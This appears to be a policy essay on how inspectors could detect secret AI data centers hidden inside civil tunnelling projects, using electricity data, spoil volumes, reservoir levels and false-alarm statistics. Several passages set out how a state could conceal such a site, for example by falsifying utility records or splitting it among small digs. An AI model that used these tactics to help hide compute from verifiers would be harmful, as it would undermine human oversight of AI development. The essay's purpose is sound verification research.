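American intelligence used power lines to estimate the size of secret Soviet nuclear plants. Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* describes how a Soviet magazine published a photograph of the control room for the Urals power grid in 1958. A board on the wall showed power stations, lines and substations, but censors had covered their names. Charles Reeves, a former grid controller from Boston who worked for the CIA, identified the facilities by comparing the board's layout with Soviet journals, reports from returned prisoners of war and photographs taken from balloons. Three large substations that no city needed showed where the nuclear sites were.

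By April 1959 Reeves had estimated that the uranium enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk used 1,000 MW (±15%), supplied by seven 110 kV lines and three 220 kV lines, and that the plutonium site at Kyshtym used 150 MW (±30%). U-2 spy plane photographs later showed that the Verkh Neyvinsk estimate was only about 10% too high. The case is encouraging because the two loads match those of the larger reference sites, but the analysts already knew what both plants made. A third site nearby used up to 100 MW, and its load didn't reveal that it produced and stored nuclear weapons.

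The CIA's economists instead subtracted a region's ordinary consumption from the electricity it generated. Suppose a region ordinarily uses 3,000 MW, and analysts know this figure to within 5%, or 150 MW. That error could hide the 150 MW site and would easily hide a 10 MW one, but a 1,000 MW site would stand out clearly. Even a clear surplus may not show analysts where the power is going. The CIA's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* reports that analysts searched satellite photographs for new industry that could explain the large amount of power in the area, and found none in the parts free of cloud.

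Records for individual customers would be much more precise. A data center's load is flat because its computers run day and night, while offices and homes use less power at night and their demand changes with the seasons. Dominion Energy's *Dominion Local Plan*, for example, lists a new substation for a data center complex whose load is expected to grow from 0.7 MW to 111 MW by 2029, with identical figures for summer and winter.

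A constant load of 10 MW is too common to identify a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above that size worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously. The United States alone has 137 identified cryptocurrency mines, with an average capacity of 75 MW. Inspectors would have to check many legitimate electricity customers for each hidden site.

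A 1,000 MW load has few explanations other than an AI data center. The largest of those cryptocurrency mines uses about 500 MW, and a new aluminium smelter would be easy to see. Meta's site may use 30% of Entergy's load in Louisiana, a state utility regulator told S&P Global (2024). A 150 MW load is less conspicuous, but so few customers use that much power that inspectors could match each one to a visible plant.

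*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Aaron Scher and colleagues, 2025) suggests that inspectors visit any facility with unusually high power use. It adds that governments could share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive. But a government hiding a data center may control the utility and could falsify its records by attributing the site's 150 MW to many real factories. Inspectors could guard against this by installing their own meters at large substations and comparing the readings with customers' bills. Neither the meters nor the bills would cover a site that runs on its own generators.

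## Can a civil construction project serve as cover?

A large civil project could hide the digging for a 10 MW data center, and sometimes for a 150 MW one. Tunnels for railways, water, mining and hydropower need the same drill rigs, trucks and explosives and leave the same heaps of rock, so images of a dig rarely show its purpose. A finished data center is easier to tell apart from a civil tunnel, because most such tunnels use little electricity.

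A state could announce a project it never means to finish, or add secret halls to a real one. A false project becomes harder to defend each year that the promised railway or canal doesn't open. A real project gives the spoil heap a true explanation, but its many contractors would have to overlook the extra halls or keep quiet about them.

### The tunnels at Tarhuna

The United States accused Libya of using a false civil project to hide a chemical weapons plant at Tarhuna, about 60 kilometres southeast of Tripoli. Libya had made mustard gas at Rabta, in what it called a pharmaceutical factory, until American pressure led it to stop in 1990. It also staged a fire there by painting burn marks on undamaged buildings. Wisconsin Project's *Libya Has Trouble Building the Most Deadly Weapons* reports that American officials thought Libya put the Tarhuna plant underground to protect it from air raids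 like those that destroyed Iraq's chemical plants in the Gulf War.

By the end of 1992 the CIA had enough satellite photographs and reports from spies to build a computer model of the site. According to Time's *Target Gaddafi, Again*, the model showed a chamber of several thousand square feet, almost three storeys high. The Los Angeles Times' *Libya Reportedly Building Another Chemical Weapons Plant* (1993) reports that intelligence officials told the press in February 1993 that Libya was disguising the plant as part of a water project. The project was the Great Man-Made River, which carries water from under the desert in southern Libya to the cities on the coast.

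The accusation became a public crisis in 1996. Arms Control Wonk's *Tarhuna CW Facility* (2007), by arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis, collects the American statements. In February 1996, the CIA's director, John Deutch, accused Libya of building the largest underground chemical weapons plant in the world. The head of military intelligence told Congress that there was "clear evidence". When reporters asked the defence secretary, William Perry, whether the United States would let the plant open, he answered "No" and did not rule out force.

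Libya denied everything, but its explanations varied. At different times it described the site as a petrochemical complex or as tunnels for the river project, according to NTI's *Libya Chemical Facilities*. The U.S. State Department said Libya had also called it a training site for the project's workers. In May 1996 the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, told Egypt's president that the American photographs were fakes, according to a Reuters report summarised in Pike's *Tarhunah chemical weapons facility* (1996). That month MEED, a Middle East business magazine, reported that he still claimed the site was part of the river project.

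An analyst could have tested these stories against the tunnels' length. NTI describes three tunnels, each 137 metres long, under 30 metres of sandstone, while NTI's *Libya Chemical Overview* gives two, 60 to 137 metres long. If such short tunnels ended inside the hill, they could not carry water anywhere. Training tunnels could well be short, so the training story was harder to refute. If the tunnels were 15 metres wide and 8 metres high on average, two or three of them, each 137 metres long, would have a total volume of 33,000 to 49,000 cubic metres, about as much as the 10 MW data center.

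The evidence for a chemical plant came mostly from Libya's purchases. In early 1994 British authorities discovered that Jowfe, a Libyan state company, had ordered two chemical production plants through a Malaysian subsidiary of a British firm. The order included an ingredient of the nerve agent soman. Jowfe also obtained specifications for 150-metre tunnels from an Austrian engineering company. Libya bought 60-ton boring machines from a German engineering company through a Thai middleman. When Germany stopped the supply of spare parts, Libya found them in Asia.

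Outsiders then disagreed about whether anyone was still working there. In late 1996 one defence expert said the work had stopped, and a Western diplomat noted little security in the area. In February 1997 Israeli intelligence sources said crews had resumed work and were installing chemical equipment. The State Department announced in December 1997 that construction had stopped, and maintained that Libya had intended to make chemical weapons there.

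Libya gave up its chemical weapons after December 2003 and let inspectors in. It declared one inactive production facility, at Rabta, and two storage sites. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons verified the declaration in March 2004 (OPCW 2004). According to Hart and Kile in *Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles*, British and American officials apparently found no underground plant at Tarhuna.

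The lack of a declaration for the Tarhuna tunnels is weak evidence that they were built for an innocent purpose. In Hart and Kile's summary of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a production facility is essentially one that has produced chemical weapons since 1946, so empty tunnels would not count. Donald Mahley, who led the American disarmament team in Libya, said that Libya had imported equipment for a second plant but left it in its shipping crates. Lewis points out that Rabta had two production lines, which may explain the second set of equipment, and suggests that Tarhuna could have been a false alarm.

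The purchases make it more likely that Tarhuna was an abandoned chemical plant than a water project, but they do not prove it. The forecast that the plant would be ready by the end of 1997 was wrong. Even so, the Congressional Research Service's *Disarming Libya* (2006) listed Tarhuna among Libya's well-known chemical weapons facilities, two pages before reporting that Libya had declared only Rabta.

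An American presidential commission compared intelligence on Libya with what inspectors found. Its chapter *Case Study* notes that chemical plants have few features that analysts can recognise in images. It also criticises analysts for treating the purchase of equipment as proof that a country could make it work. Similarly, observers who found a tunnel and an unexplained order for AI chips would have good reason to ask for a visit, but no proof that the chips were going into the tunnel.

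### Pumped-storage hydropower

A pumped-storage plant is the best civil cover for a large buried data center, because it needs large caverns, a heavy power line and plenty of water. It connects two reservoirs at different heights. When electricity is cheap, the plant pumps water up, and when demand is high it lets the water run down again through turbines. The flow follows from the power and the height:

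*flow = power ÷ (efficiency × density of water × gravity × height)*

A hydroelectric plant that generates 1,000 MW from a fall of 500 metres at 90% efficiency needs about 230 cubic metres of water a second. Carrying that flow at 5 metres a second requires a tunnel 7.6 metres across. A 150 MW data center cooled with river water would use 3.6 cubic metres a second, less than 2% of the plant's flow.

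The turbines usually stand in a machine hall deep inside the mountain. A hall 200 metres long, 25 metres wide and 50 metres high, roughly the size needed for a large plant, has a volume of 250,000 cubic metres. With eight floors instead of turbines, it would provide 40,000 square metres of floor space, enough for about 130 MW at the central estimate. A state could therefore fit almost the whole 150 MW site into a cavern that hydropower engineers would expect to see on the plans. But the plant could not generate electricity without turbines, so a state that wanted lasting cover would have to dig separate halls for the turbines and the data center.

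The extra rock from a data center's halls may be impossible to notice. The plan for Snowy 2.0 includes 7 million cubic metres of loose spoil. A 10 MW data center would add less than 1% to that, a 150 MW one would add 12%, and a 1,000 MW one would add 77%.

An analyst who compares the spoil heap with the published design has to allow for errors in both. At a bulking factor of 1.5, Snowy 2.0's spoil corresponds to 4.7 million cubic metres of rock in place, equivalent to a round tunnel 11 metres across running the full 47 kilometres of the scheme's tunnels. If the real tunnels were 30 centimetres wider than the analyst assumed, they would yield another 250,000 cubic metres, almost half the rock from the 150 MW site. Uncertainty in the bulking factor produces an even larger error. The comparison works much better for a small plant. If the design accounts for only 1.5 million cubic metres of loose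 rock, the 150 MW site would enlarge the heap by more than half.

Electricity meters would expose the larger sites. A pumped-storage plant typically returns 75 to 80% of the energy it takes from the grid, whereas a data center returns nothing. A 1,000 MW plant that pumps for six hours a day takes 6,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) and later returns about 4,700, or 78%. A 150 MW data center on the same connection would draw about 4,100 MWh a day, including cooling, and reduce the apparent return to 46%. A 10 MW data center would reduce it only to 75%, which is still within the normal range.

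An observer without meter data can watch the reservoirs. To generate 4,700 MWh from a fall of 500 metres, the plant has to release nearly 4 million cubic metres of water. That would lower a reservoir with a surface of one square kilometre by almost 4 metres, enough to move the shoreline visibly in sharp images. If the upper reservoir stays level for months after the official opening, the plant isn't storing energy, and any power flowing in must have another use. Droughts and breakdowns can also idle a plant, so the observer should first ask the operator why the level hasn't changed. A reservoir that rises and falls normally shows that the turbines work but doesn't rule out a data center beside them.

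Construction time is less useful for detecting a hidden data center, because Snowy 2.0 has already been under construction for longer than the 150 MW site should take from first blast to working computers. Crews could install the racks while others installed the turbines, and nobody outside would notice 160 more truckloads. If the data center fell behind schedule, however, deliveries would continue and new cooling equipment would appear after the plant had opened. Extra portals would also be suspicious, but the builder could avoid them by branching off the plant's access tunnel.

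### Metros, road tunnels and mines

Other projects match a data center less evenly. The ratings in the table are rough judgements, and single projects can differ a great deal.

| Pretext | Volume of rock | Location | Power once finished | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumped storage | Very large | Mountains with water | Very high, in both directions | 5 to 10 years |
| Metro | Very large, but spread over many stations | Cities | Moderate, low at night | 5 to 10 years or more |
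| Road or railway tunnel | Medium to very large | Along the route | Low for roads, moderate for railways | 3 to 15 years |
| Water tunnel | Medium to large | Between source and users | Low without pumps | 3 to 10 years |
| Underground mine | Large and growing | At the ore | Moderate to high | Decades |
| Declared military site | Unknown to outsiders | Almost anywhere | Unknown to outsiders | Open-ended |

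A metro project could hide much of the rock dug out for a buried data center. The 1.5 million tonnes from the 150 MW site would have added about a fifth to the 7 million tonnes from London's Crossrail. Trucks and spoil barges attract little attention in a city that is building a railway, and cooling towers could pass as equipment for the surrounding buildings. But thousands of people work on a metro, many more live above it, and its running tunnels are too narrow to contain wide halls. An analyst could compare the number of shafts with the published stations and emergency exits. They could also check electricity use at night, when most metros use far less but a data center's load hardly changes.

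Excavated rock is even easier to hide in the longest road and railway tunnel projects. The same 1.5 million tonnes is about 6% of the rock excavated for the Gotthard Base Tunnel. Such tunnels often have intermediate access points, where crews could start a side cavern without a new portal. But a finished road tunnel needs power only for lights, fans and pumps, so a 230 kV substation beside one would require an explanation. An electric railway uses more power, but its load rises and falls as trains pass.

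A working mine could serve as cover for decades because it normally produces waste rock and uses explosives, heavy trucks and a large power connection. A mine that brings up 5 million tonnes a year moves as much rock in less than four months as builders would remove for the 150 MW site. The best check is to compare the mine's power use and waste rock with its ore output. If the mine uses 150 MW more than before but ships no more metal, or if its waste heap grows while its mill is idle, something else is probably going on underground.

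### Military sites and the Beijing complex

Excavation at a declared military site needs no civil project as cover. The army can close the roads and refuse to answer questions, and because it publishes no design, analysts have nothing to compare the spoil heap with. But foreign intelligence services already watch such sites closely.

China's new military complex near Beijing is a current example. The Financial Times revealed it on 30 January 2025, according to Straight Arrow News' *China building military base 10x larger than the Pentagon*. The newspaper's satellite images, from Planet Labs, showed a construction site of about 6 square kilometres, 30 kilometres southwest of the city, according to Global Construction Review's *China building 'doomsday fortress' 10 times bigger than Pentagon*. More than 100 cranes were at work, and military experts suspected that the excavations would hold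 bunkers for officials in a nuclear war.

Taiwan News adds that work probably began in mid-2024. It quotes Renny Babiarz, the imagery analyst who also commented on the new tunnel at Lop Nur. He saw signs of several "possible underground facilities" with passages between them, but said a full assessment would need more information.

Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, speculates in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that the complex could hide a data center for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. This is his personal opinion and does not come from the Financial Times. He argues that the command center would justify heavy security, that a nearby lake could supply cooling water and partly mask the heat, and that training works best on one large campus. He also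 says that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, and calls his review preliminary and non-specialist.

The complex's size is weak evidence, because almost any large base would be big enough to hold a data center. Under the layout described earlier, even a 1,000 MW data center would take up only about a tenth of the 6 square kilometres. Webster compares the complex with a 92-acre (37-hectare) campus that Meta plans in Louisiana. That figure probably covers only Meta's buildings, since the main substation there will occupy another 22 hectares. He also says that China would try to conceal any evidence of a secret AI program. That may be true, but it makes his theory very hard to test, because a lack of evidence cannot count for much against it.

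Electricity supply is a better way to tell a command bunker from a data center. A bunker probably needs tens of megawatts at most for lights, air and communications, while a 1,000 MW data center would need 500 kV lines and a very large substation. The open excavations also help, because when builders dig from above and add the roof later, archived images can show the width, depth and layout of the rooms, which images of a mountain tunnel do not show.

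### How many alarms would be false?

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when almost every dig is innocent. Norway excavates an average of about 4 million cubic metres a year. If a typical project removes 100,000 cubic metres a year, about 40 are under way there at any time. A country that tunnels 25 times as much would have 1,000. These are rough estimates based on an assumed project size, and the real counts could be several times higher or lower.

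Suppose that one of the 1,000 digs is for a hidden data center. Analysts have a test, such as a heap that looks too large for the published design, which flags 90% of covert digs and 5% of innocent ones. They can expect 0.9 correct alarms and 999 × 0.05, or about 50, false ones. The chance that any one alarm is right is

*0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 50) ≈ 2%*

A second sign with the same error rates greatly improves this if its errors are independent of the first sign's. The second sign might be a power line too large for the declared purpose. The table counts only digs that show every sign.

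| Signs required | Chance of catching the covert dig | Expected false alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 50 | 2% |
| Two | 81% | 2.5 | 24% |
| Three | 73% | 0.1 | 85% |

Requiring another sign makes an alarm more credible but also lets more covert digs escape. Real signs are also rarely independent. If half of the 50 false alarms came from pumped-storage plants, which all have heavy power lines, about 26 false alarms would remain after the second test, and the chance that an alarm is right would be 3% instead of 24%. For a hydropower plant, the balance of electricity in and out would be a much better second sign.

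Analysts can also narrow the list of digs before they apply any test. If only 100 of the 1,000 are large enough for the 150 MW site, the same 5% error rate gives five false alarms, and an alarm based on a single sign has a 15% chance of being right. The state could get around this filter by splitting its data center among several small sites.

The calculation also assumes that a covert dig exists. If only one in ten such countries had a covert dig, an alarm based on a single sign would be right about 0.2% of the time, and an alarm based on two signs about 3%. Evidence that a state has acquired many untraced chips would therefore make each suspicious dig there more likely to be the covert one, even if nobody knew where the chips were.

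### What an inspection adds

Suppose that inspectors recognise 95% of the hidden data centers they visit and wrongly accuse 1% of innocent sites. If they visit all 51 or so digs that show one sign, a positive finding is 63% likely to be right. If they visit only the three or so that show two signs, the figure is 97%. Racks of AI chips would be almost conclusive evidence, so the real figure for a working site should be higher.

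An early visit would be much less conclusive, as it was at Kumchang-ri. If inspectors of an unfinished site recognised 60% of data centers and wrongly suspected 20% of other projects, a positive finding at a site that had already shown two signs would be right only about half the time. The inspectors would have to return when builders installed the cables and cooling pipes.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how national intelligence agencies tell international nuclear inspectors about suspected secret facilities, which the inspectors then investigate. An older system that concentrated on declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Stronger agreements have since made it politically easier to ask for access to suspect sites. Baker finds no known major failure under these agreements, though a facility that nobody has discovered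 would not appear in that record.

Inspectors could not work through 51 alarms if each visit required months of talks. An agreement could allow short visits to any large underground project. Inspectors could check the site against its published design by counting the halls, measuring the tunnels and following the largest cables to see where they end.
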